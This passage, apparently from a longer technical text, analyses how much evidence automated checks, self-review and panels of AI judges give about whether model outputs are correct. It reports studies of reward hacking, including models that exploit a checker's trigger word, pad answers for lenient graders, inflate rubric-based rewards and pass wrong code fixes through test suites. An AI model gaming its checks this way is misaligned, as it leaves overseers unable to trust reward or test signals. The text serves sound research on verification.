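A capable producer has probably already avoided the mistakes that are easiest to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models judge one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B, so α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. The comparison covered only problems on which every producer had made a mistake, so harder problems don't explain the difference. Weak models more often contradicted themselves, while strong ones followed an early mistake to a consistent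 but wrong conclusion. Even if Qwen2.5-72B accepted every correct solution from Qwen3-32B, its acceptance would multiply the odds that a solution is correct by only 1.2.

Filtering therefore helps weaker producers more. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter two Gemma models' answers to one set of 181 mathematics problems, the gap between the models shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5.

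When a checker gives scores, a supervisor can sometimes undo the rise in α by resetting the threshold for passing. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, models trained to score answers. At a fixed threshold, 16 of them passed wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each producer's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still passed the larger model's wrong answers more often, which is what chance would give. The reward models had scored the larger model's answers higher whether they were right or wrong. A unit test only passes or fails, so it has no threshold to reset.

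### When the producer aims to pass

A better producer raises the false-accept rate α even without optimising for passing, and one that does optimise for it can raise α much further. Aksu treats this as a game in which the checker stays fixed and the producer chooses its outputs to maximise acceptances. The worst-case false-accept rate, α†, is the highest acceptance rate that any producer of wrong outputs can achieve. Aksu calls a checker robust at level Λ, where Λ > 1, if β/α† is at least Λ.

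Theorem 11.2 of *Odds Law* states that the results on stacking checks still hold under optimisation if every check is robust, with β/α† in place of β/α. If α† equals β, acceptance is no evidence that an optimising producer's output is correct, however well the check performs on ordinary outputs. The theorem follows because the odds rule uses only the acceptance rates for correct and wrong outputs, and α† is the highest possible rate for wrong ones.

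If a test always gives the same verdict on the same answer, then α† = 1 on any single problem where even one wrong answer passes, because the producer can submit that answer every time. Over many problems, α† is the share on which some wrong answer passes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checks in training, reports that an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed on 28.5% of the tasks it tried from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. A better attacker might find more, so α† for those tests is at least 0.285. In the worst case, a pass multiplies the odds that a fix is correct by at most 3.5.

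If α† is greater than β, passing becomes evidence that an answer is wrong. Reversing the verdicts makes a checker with Λ below 1 useful when the producer isn't trying to get a particular verdict, but here the producer could respond to the reversal by aiming for rejections.

The theorem also still assumes that different checks err independently, which is harder to justify against an optimiser. Suppose an attacker can beat each of two test suites on 30% of problems. If the suites' weaknesses are unrelated, it can beat both on 9%. If both suites fail on the same problems and accept the same wrong answers there, it can still beat both on 30%, and the second suite adds no protection.

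### How much selection defeats a check

The worst case assumes that the producer can find any wrong answer that passes. KL divergence gives a measure of how far its behaviour has to change to use them. Let Q(y) be the probability that a wrong output from the original producer is y. Outputs that pass the test make up a fraction α of this distribution. A producer that keeps only those outputs has the distribution Q(y)/α over them and zero elsewhere. Its divergence from the original is the average of

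ln((Q(y)/α) / Q(y)) = ln(1/α)

Every term is the same, so the average is exactly ln(1/α) nats. This is also the smallest change that makes every wrong output pass. For any other distribution P over the wrong outputs that pass,

D(P||Q) = ln(1/α) + D(P||Q given acceptance)

and the last term is never negative.

A pass gives ln(β/α) nats of evidence, which is at most ln(1/α), reached when β = 1. Selection on wrong outputs would destroy all of that evidence if it also amounted to ln(1/α) nats. For α = 0.2, both quantities are 1.61 nats, and someone drawing wrong answers at random would need five attempts on average to find one that passes. For α = 0.001, both are 6.91 nats, and it would take a thousand attempts on average.

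A much smaller change in the distribution of wrong outputs is enough to weaken the test partially. Raising α from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the likelihood ratio, which removes 0.69 nats of evidence from each pass. The smallest change that does this has a divergence of only 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.10 nats.

Resampling also keeps only wrong answers that pass, but it filters correct answers the same way, so accuracy in the example stays at 0.60. Accuracy falls if the producer gets better at passing the test with wrong answers but no better at finding correct ones. If all its wrong answers passed while p stayed at 0.27 and β at 0.8, only 23% of accepted answers would be correct, compared with 27% without a test.

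### Training against a check

Reinforcement learning can have this effect. The model writes several answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A wrong answer that passes earns the same reward as a correct one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives conditions under which training favours wrong answers, and describes cases where the feedback is not enough to tell wrong answers from correct ones.

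Training often works even when the checker makes random mistakes. Correct answers earn a reward with probability β and wrong ones with probability α, so on average training pushes towards correct answers as long as β is larger than α. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. A Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. A Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, so the tolerance for mistakes varies.

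Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger do far more damage. In arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept any answer containing the word "python". Training with this checker ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a correct one. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi report that some leaky programming tests inflated the training reward without lowering accuracy on new tasks, apparently because the model never learned to exploit the leaks. They conclude that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the model can find and reproduce its errors.

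For the same reason, a model can exploit one test more than another with the same α. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) describes training on 64 problems, each with exactly one wrong answer that the checker accepted. The model exploited the checker more when more of the problems shared the same wrong answer, although the false-accept rate measured beforehand stayed constant. A model that finds the shared answer on one problem can use it on the others.

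Learned graders offer many such loopholes. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using another language model to grade each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they checked the criteria the grader had newly marked as satisfied and counted a mark as wrong if three stronger models all disagreed with it. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of wrong marks rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model lost a quarter of its gains between steps 200 and 450.

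With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrong marks stayed at 15–21% on medical questions and 19–28% on scientific ones, with no upward trend. But the list of criteria was an imperfect test. Judges who compared the answers without the list preferred the original model to the one trained with the stronger grader. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise.

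These results are measured against the judgments of other models, which can also be wrong. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. A model trained against a lenient checker learned to pad its answers. By the end of training, the checker gave it a score of 0.940, but its true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667.

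Proof checkers are Aksu's main example of a robust check. A program such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Barring a bug in the checker, α† is zero for whether the proof establishes the formal statement, and it stays zero however hard the producer searches for an invalid proof that passes.

A proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 flaws, including statements that are true for trivial reasons. They also describe a system that automatically translates a model's answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them. Of the answers it accepts, 84.5% are correct.

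## A model reviews its own answer

Most questions have neither a test suite nor a proof checker, so developers often ask the model to review its own answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model revises its answer without outside help, such as search results, program output or a person's comments.

Early results were poor. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) found that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning and sometimes did worse after trying. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly et al., 2025) found that performance on reasoning and planning tasks collapsed when models criticised their own work, but rose significantly when a sound outside checker reviewed it instead. Aksu's theorem on shared evidence seems to explain these failures.

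### The argument that self-review adds nothing

Let Z be all the information the model has: the question, the answer and its working, any attached image, and what the model learned in training. Rereading changes none of this, so every verdict depends on the same Z. By the data-processing inequality, no sequence of these verdicts can support a better decision than the best one based on Z. Aksu concludes that the likelihood ratios of further readings approach 1. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Kwan Soo Shin (2026) conjectures that a similar limit applies to any reasoning process in which each step depends only on the one before and no new evidence is added.

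A second verdict can still add information if the first did not extract all the information in Z, as with the lenient and the strict reviewer. This can happen because the first verdict is noisy or because the model has not done the computation that would settle the question.

### Averaging out noise

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may accept an answer on one reading and reject it on the next. Suppose that someone who read the evidence perfectly would have β = 0.8 and α = 0.2, but the model misreads the evidence one time in five, independently on each reading. A single reading then accepts a correct answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and a wrong one with probability 0.32. Taking the majority verdict of several readings gives these rates:

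| Readings | β | α | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 3.7 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.20 | 4.0 |

Rereading nearly doubles the likelihood ratio and then stops helping, because the evidence itself is misleading one time in five. A supervisor who treated five acceptances in a row as independent checks would multiply the odds by 2.125⁵ = 43, when the true factor is 4.0. If the answer started with a 55% chance of being correct, she would raise that to 98% instead of 83%.

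The successive acceptances multiply the odds by 2.1, 1.5, 1.2, 1.04 and 1.01. Aksu's collapse towards 1 therefore describes the fifth reading well, but not the second.

Repeated readings are especially useful for finding flaws in long proofs. A model that detects a particular flaw in only 5% of its readings will detect it at least once in 64 readings with probability 96%. If it never detects the flaw, more readings won't help. False alarms also build up. A model that wrongly reports a flaw in 1% of its readings of a sound proof will raise at least one false alarm in 64 readings with probability 47%.

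*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek reduced this problem while training a mathematical model. After a model had read a proof several times, further passes checked whether each flaw it reported was real, which is easier than finding flaws. A flaw counted only if most of these passes confirmed it. In the last two rounds of training, marks produced this way replaced human marks entirely, and quality checks found that they agreed well with experts' judgements.

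### Complete evidence and limited computation

For a calculation or a proof, the question and the answer together determine whether the answer is correct. Someone with unlimited computing power who read the claim that 347 × 286 = 99,342 would know whether it was true, so I(C; Z) is as large as it can be and the data-processing limit rules nothing out. An ordinary reader would have to do the multiplication to find out.

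She could first check the last digit. The last digits of the two factors multiply to 7 × 6 = 42, so the product must end in 2, and the claimed answer does. Suppose the wrong answers she sees are spread evenly over all last digits and all remainders after division by nine. Then this check passes every correct answer and one in ten wrong answers, so Λ = 10.

Next, she could add up the digits of each number to find its remainder after division by nine. The remainders of 347 and 286 are 5 and 7, and 5 × 7 = 35 has remainder 8. The digits of 99,342 add up to 27, which has remainder 0, so the claim is wrong. This check passes one in nine wrong answers, whatever their last digit. Passing both checks multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 90.

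Both checks use the same digits, yet they are conditionally independent. A second check can therefore add evidence without any new facts, but only if it uses a different computation from the first. Swapping two digits of the right answer, 99,242, gives 92,942, which has the same last digit and digit sum, so a reader who used only these two checks would always accept it.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined a measure that takes the observer's abilities into account. Let V be the set of prediction methods that an observer can use. Each method f takes evidence x and gives a probability f[x](y) to every possible answer y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any of these methods achieves:

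H_V(Y|X) = lowest value, over f in V, of the average of −log f[x](y)

H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer sees no evidence. The usable information in X about Y is the difference:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information. In the multiplication example, if half of the claimed answers are correct, the mutual information between a claim and its correctness is one bit. A reader who can compare only last digits has 0.76 bits of usable information, one who can also compare remainders has 0.96, and one who can do the whole multiplication has the full bit.

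Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. With unlimited computation, anyone could work out the plain text from the encrypted text, so the two carry the same Shannon information. But a person who can only read ordinary language learns almost nothing from the encrypted text and a great deal from the plain text. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) extends this work by measuring how much structure an observer with limited computation can learn from data, leaving out content that looks random to that observer.

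The data-processing limit still applies when Z doesn't settle the question. If a scan doesn't show a tumour, or a model never learned of a court ruling, more thought won't supply the missing fact. The limit also applies if V already covers everything a model can do within its computing budget, including transforming the evidence with some function t and then judging the result. Any method for judging t(X) is then also a method for judging X, so I_V(t(X)→Y) cannot exceed I_V(X→Y). A second pass can therefore help only if it gives the model more computation than the first pass did, or leads it to use its computation differently.

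### When revising pays

A second pass can spoil correct answers as well as repair wrong ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, measured both effects. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and h the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p)r − ph

which is positive when r/h is greater than p/(1 − p), the odds that the first answer is correct. A model that is right half the time gains if it repairs a larger share of its wrong answers than it spoils of its correct ones. A model that is right 90% of the time needs a repair rate nine times its spoiling rate. Three of Zhang's results show how much the starting point matters:

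| Model and task | First answers correct | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic word problems | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, arithmetic word problems | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their mistakes. The larger one changed a much smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones, but it still lost accuracy because it had so few mistakes to correct. The smaller model's gain may come partly from redoing each calculation, which doesn't require any ability to spot mistakes.

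Zhang tested 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on questions about a passage, 10 of 28 on arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on a task about inferring causes from correlations. This pattern fits the argument about computation, since answering a question about a short passage takes few steps and leaves less for a second pass to add. Zhang also tried five wordings of the revision request with 11 models on the passage questions. All five lowered average accuracy, but a neutral request lowered it least. When pressed to switch their answers, the models changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

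Self-review works best where checking is much easier than solving. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models satisfiability problems, in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition in a long list holds. Finding a solution can be very hard, but checking one only requires going through the list. Self-review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 76% to 94%. No model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong.

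The same five models gained only 1 to 7 points on expert-level multiple-choice questions, and two of them got slightly worse on multiple-choice reasoning problems. Across about 23 kinds of reasoning task, self-review helped more where answers were easier to check (rank correlation 0.65).

 Other language models had rated how easy the answers were to check, so this figure is only a rough guide.

### Reasoning models

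Newer models write out long working before they answer, and often question their own results as they go. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what eight such models did after first reaching a complete answer, using five sets of mathematics problems. More than 90% of the later reflections kept the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a correct one. This rechecking took up between 17% and 48% of the text and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. These figures leave out any mistakes the models caught before their first complete answer.

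Asking a reasoning model for a separate revision can also fail. In Zhang's test on arithmetic problems, Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 of its 99 wrong answers but spoiled 31 of its 1,220 correct ones, a net loss of four. It repaired wrong answers at about 11 times the rate at which it spoiled correct ones, but it had started with about 12 correct answers for every wrong one. Zhang also capped the length of the model's reasoning, and about half of the first attempts reached the cap, so the model might do better with a higher limit.

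Some failures of self-review occur even though the model has the information it needs. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most of the models tested missed errors in their own output that they could correct when the same errors came from outside. On arithmetic problems, they produced 2.8 times as many phrases signalling a correction when the error came from outside. Inserting a word such as "But" or "However" after a model's own error made the model more likely to correct it, although such a word doesn't indicate where the error is.

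Training can bring out this ability. Before Shao and colleagues trained their proof-writing model to assess itself, it tended to call its proofs correct even when a separate checking model easily found flaws in them. They then based about a quarter of its reward on how well it assessed its proofs, so that admitting a flaw scored higher than falsely claiming success. On 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained model's proofs improved as it reviewed and revised them up to seven times. The proofs it rated highest were also much better than its average proof.

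DeepSeek's own checking model produced those scores, but human experts graded the results on several competitions. For these competitions, a single model wrote the proofs, read each one 64 times and revised them. It solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it usually identified real flaws in its proof.

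These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that self-review adds nothing. The model received no outside evidence while it worked on a problem, but some of its skill at checking came from people, because experts had marked proofs for its training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training small models to check their own solutions also made them much more accurate at judging those solutions and better at judging other models' solutions.

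### The Japanese bar examination

A legal examination depends on remembered facts as well as reasoning. Andrew Shin (2026), in *Self-Verification is All You Need To Pass The Japanese Bar Examination*, tested versions of GPT-4.1 on the multiple-choice part of the 2024 examination, which has 175 points and a pass mark of 93. In the self-review step, the model saw the question and its own answer again, with an instruction to change the answer only if it was clearly wrong. It had no access to legal texts. The average scores over three runs were:

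| Version of GPT-4.1 | Without self-review | With self-review |
|---|---|---|
| Given a few example questions | 68.3 | 76.3 |
| Trained on single true-or-false statements | 64.0 | 80.7 |
| Trained on questions in the examination's own format | 92.3 | 94.7 |

Self-review helped all three versions, but the paper's title exaggerates its role. Training on questions in the right format added 24 points, and self-review then added 2.4. That lifted the average over the pass mark, but the best run without self-review had already matched that mark.

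Shin suggests that the second pass draws out knowledge the model already has and corrects inconsistencies between the parts of an answer. Some of the gain may come simply from correcting the length of answers, which is real self-correction but takes no legal knowledge. Many questions ask for a string of digits, one for each legal statement. On one question with three statements, the version trained on single statements gave four digits and scored nothing. After self-review it gave three digits, which earned a point although they were still not all correct. Shin acknowledges that self-review can't ensure a correct answer when the model's knowledge of the law is wrong or out of date.

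### Questions about medical images

Self-review did much worse in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh conversation with the image in view. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. They accepted correct answers only slightly more often, and the averages for the five question sets imply that an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by 1.05 to 1.3.

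The models were also especially likely to miss their own mistakes. When all six judged one another's wrong answers and their own without knowing who had written them, the odds that a model accepted an answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high if the answer was its own, after allowing for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were. A general preference for their own answers explains part of this, but on average the preference was stronger when the answer was wrong.

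Hiding the original answer and asking the model to solve the question from scratch helped little. In 79% of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Agreement between a model's two attempts was therefore weak evidence that either was right.

A further experiment tested whether extra facts would help. Five models judged statements about whether the centre of an annotated region lay to the left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. Half of the statements were true. The models received no extra fact, the coordinate that decided the question, or the region's other coordinate, which was equally accurate but irrelevant. Each condition covered the same 400 combinations of model and statement:

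| Extra fact | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Irrelevant coordinate | 44% |
| Deciding coordinate | 57% |

The deciding coordinate helped but the irrelevant one did not, so a fact's usefulness depends on whether it distinguishes a correct answer from a wrong one. Jin and colleagues decided to count unreadable verdicts as failures after seeing that some outputs were unreadable. The advantage remained when they made the least favourable assumptions about those outputs.

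Decisive evidence is not enough if the checker can't use it reliably. When the models were given the deciding coordinate, they only had to compare one number with the midpoint, but they were still wrong or gave no clear verdict 43% of the time.

Jin and colleagues also found a way, called MirageCheck, for a model to get more information from an image without outside facts. After accepting an answer, the model solves the question again without seeing that answer. If the two answers differ, it writes a neutral question about the visual detail that would decide between them, and answers it in a fresh conversation that shows only the image. The model then judges which answer this observation supports, without knowing which was the original. If the observation supports the new answer, the model withdraws its acceptance of the original.

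MirageCheck lowered the average false-accept rate to 40%. It also rejected more correct answers, which lowered the true-accept rate from about 84% to 62%. Overall, an acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was correct by about 1.6, compared with 1.15 for ordinary self-review. On the hardest set of questions, MirageCheck separated correct from wrong answers no better than ordinary self-review.

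The models then revised their answers over five rounds, using their own verdicts as feedback. With ordinary self-review, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it ended at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the loss but produced almost no improvement.

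## Panels of AI judges

A model may miss its own mistakes, but other models might catch them. Developers therefore often ask several language models to judge the same output and accept the majority verdict. How much evidence a panel adds depends on whether the judges make different mistakes.

The mathematical case for voting dates from 1785, when the French mathematician Condorcet showed that majority votes become more accurate as juries grow, if jurors are each right more than half the time and err independently. If nine such jurors are each right 67.5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority vote is right 87% of the time. With 101 jurors, it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

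### Programs written by separate teams

Software engineers tested the independence assumption long before language models. They hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and letting the programs vote. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities write 27 versions of a program that decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, then ran every version on a million test inputs.

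Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. The programmers had worked separately, but some inputs posed difficulties that led several of them to make mistakes. Voting could still remove the failures that affected only one version, but an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

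### Nine judges and 1,000 sentence pairs

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) ran a similar test on nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common label as correct.

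The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%.

To find out what independent judges would have achieved, Kohli measured how often each judge confused one label with another, separately for pairs on which people disagreed a little, moderately or a lot. A simulation then drew every vote independently at those rates. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 points more often than the real one. (It can beat Condorcet's 87% because, with three labels, the wrong votes may split between two wrong answers.)

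Differences in difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when Kohli used ten levels of difficulty instead of three. However, these levels reflect how much people disagreed, so the simulation would not account for any sentences that are easy for people but hard for every model.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair on average. In about half of these cases, the panel labelled the pair a contradiction and people did not, so the judges seem to share a bias towards that label.

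Even so, unanimity was evidence that an answer was right. Kohli's percentages imply these counts:

| | Panel's answer right | Panel's answer wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges unanimous | 290 | 29 | 90.9% |
| Judges divided | 430 | 251 | 63.1% |
| All pairs | 720 | 280 | 72.0% |

Unanimity raised the odds that the panel's answer was right from 2.6:1 to 10:1, a factor of 3.9. That is about as much evidence as one acceptance from the checker with β = 0.8 and α = 0.2. One in 11 unanimous answers was wrong, compared with about one in 5,000 if the judges had been independent.

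Kohli tried several ways to make the panel more accurate. Giving extra weight to the more accurate judges raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, to 72.2%. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, because models from the same family shared only slightly more errors than models from different families. The pair with the most similar errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies.

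### Effective panel size

The "two effective votes" in Kohli's title come from a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys. Suppose each of k judges is wrong with probability q. Write 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, so that each judge's score has variance q(1 − q), and let φ be the correlation between the scores of any two judges. The share of the panel that is wrong is the average of the k scores, and its variance is

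[k q(1 − q) + k(k − 1) φ q(1 − q)] / k² = q(1 − q) × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be q(1 − q)/n. The two variances are equal when

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This n is the effective size of the panel. In Kohli's test the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges had an effective size of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. At the same correlation, five judges would have an effective size of 1.95, and no panel, however large, could exceed 1/0.391 = 2.56.

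Effective size describes how much the vote share varies from one item to the next. It doesn't measure information in bits, and it doesn't determine how accurate the panel is. To see this, imagine two very large panels whose judges are each wrong 32.5% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.391:

- On 39.1% of items, the judges in one panel all copy a single judge, and on the rest they err independently. The majority is right 67.5% of the time when they copy and practically always when they don't, which makes 87% overall.
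- The other panel faces a mixture of items. On 30% of them, each judge is wrong 77% of the time, and on the rest 13% of the time. The majority gets every confusing item wrong and is right 70% of the time.

Both panels have an effective size of 2.56, but one makes more than twice as many mistakes as the other. A low effective size is a good warning that judges are redundant, but a supervisor still has to measure how often unanimous verdicts are wrong to know how far to trust them.

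### When something misleads the whole panel

When some items are confusing, adding judges to a panel eventually stops helping. Each item has some probability of misleading a judge. As the panel grows, chance affects the vote less and the share of wrong votes on an item approaches that probability. The majority therefore ends up wrong on every item where the probability is above one half.

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the resulting error floor for yes-or-no questions. In their model, each judge has a score on each question,

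Z = √ρ U + √(1 − ρ) ξ

where U is the same for all judges and ξ is separate for each. Both follow a standard bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. U stands for the circumstances that the judges share, such as misleading wording or a gap in everyone's training data, and ρ sets how much those circumstances matter.

A judge errs when Z falls below a threshold t. If Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below x, then setting t = Φ⁻¹(ε) gives each judge an overall error rate of ε. Once U is known, the probability that a judge errs is

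Φ((t − √ρ U) / √(1 − ρ))

This is above one half exactly when t − √ρ U is positive, which means U < t/√ρ. The probability that U is so low is the error floor:

error floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ)

Turkmen and colleagues prove that, under this model, no way of combining the votes can push the panel's error rate below a certain floor. For judges who are each wrong 20% of the time, that floor is 3% when ρ = 0.2, 13% when ρ = 0.55 and 19% when ρ = 0.9.

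Kohli's judges had an error rate of 32.5% and an error correlation of φ = 0.391, which together correspond to a correlation of ρ = 0.59 between their underlying scores. The error floor is then 28%, so even an unlimited panel of such judges would be right only 72% of the time, the same accuracy the nine real judges achieved. The match is partly luck, because the model allows only two answers and Kohli's task had three, but it suggests that nine judges were enough to get nearly all the benefit of voting.

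Turkmen and colleagues also measured ρ for real models. Among twelve models answering medical questions, the average was 0.55, with values of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. On film reviews, which the models classified as positive or negative with 91–96% accuracy, the average was 0.90, meaning that the few mistakes they made were mostly on the same reviews.

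### Shared blind spots

Some panels use a stricter rule than majority voting and reject an output if any judge finds a flaw. Gutiérrez (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks*, derives a floor for this rule too. Suppose a fraction c of wrong claims falls in a blind spot that all the judges share, and each judge independently catches any other wrong claim with probability s. Then the fraction of wrong claims that gets past m judges is

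c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵐ

Extra judges shrink the second term, but the total never falls below c. If 20% of claims are wrong and a tenth of those lie in the blind spot, at least 2% of all claims will be wrong and undetected, however many judges read them.

The blind spot also limits the evidence from unanimous approval. The panel's false-accept rate is at least c, so its approval can multiply the odds that a claim is correct by at most 1/c. In practice the limit is lower, because every extra judge brings another chance of a false alarm. With c = 0.1 and s = 0.5, and judges who each wrongly flag 5% of correct claims, the results are:

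| Judges | Correct claims approved by all | Wrong claims approved by all | Likelihood ratio of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 86% | 21% | 4.0 |
| 7 | 70% | 11% | 6.5 |
| 20 | 36% | 10% | 3.6 |

A panel of seven judges catches nearly all the errors it can detect, and adding more judges mostly adds rejections of correct claims. Gutiérrez concludes that only a new source of information, such as a tool, a human expert or a formal check, can reduce c. The theory doesn't give the size of c, so a supervisor would have to estimate it from errors that someone else had found.

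### When more calls lower precision

Under majority voting, one false alarm can't sink a correct answer. But asking more judges can still lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates of a single call to a judge, and let Tₖ and Fₖ be the rates for the majority of k calls. The majority's likelihood ratio is Tₖ/Fₖ, so precision is lower with k calls than with one exactly when

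Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁

Voting lowers precision when it increases false accepts by a larger factor than true accepts. Iyengar derived this condition from the formula for resampling.

Voting amplifies whichever verdict is more common. If 75% of judge calls accept a wrong answer, a large panel's majority will almost certainly accept it. In an example from Iyengar, 60% of wrong answers are this convincing, and calls accept the others only 5% of the time. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, and a very large panel accepts 60%.

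Whether this does harm depends on how the judges treat correct answers. Suppose 40% of the producer's answers are correct and every call accepts the same 90% of those. Voting then doesn't change which correct answers are accepted, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If each call instead accepts any correct answer with probability 0.6, a large panel accepts them all, and precision rises from 46% to 53%. The false-accept rate rises by the same amount in both cases.

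Iyengar tested the condition on verdicts from eight AI judges, sending each call to one of them at random. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a single call accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of correct ones. A majority vote of nine calls accepted 53.4% of wrong answers and 95.5% of correct ones. The condition held because acceptance of wrong answers rose by a larger factor (1.052) than acceptance of correct answers (1.026). The likelihood ratio of an acceptance therefore fell from 1.84 to 1.79.

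The judges often accepted the same wrong answers. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at the same average rate, the figure would have been about 15%.

The practical harm was small. On 61% of the problems, nine calls lowered the precision that unlimited resampling could reach, but the average over all problems barely changed. The supervisor would mainly have wasted eight calls per answer. Voting worked well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for correct answers by 7%. When the producer wrote 64 answers per question, the system returned a correct one 4.8 percentage points more often. A supervisor therefore can't tell whether more calls will help without testing the judges on answers she knows to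 be right or wrong.

### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in two large collections of multiple-choice results. In one, 71 models each answered about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. In the other collection, which covered 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

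Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more mistakes. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies, which makes it harder to assemble a panel that is both accurate and diverse.

Agreement above chance doesn't prove that models share a defect, though. Exam writers include tempting wrong options, and people choose the same ones too. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share errors, because they would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong.

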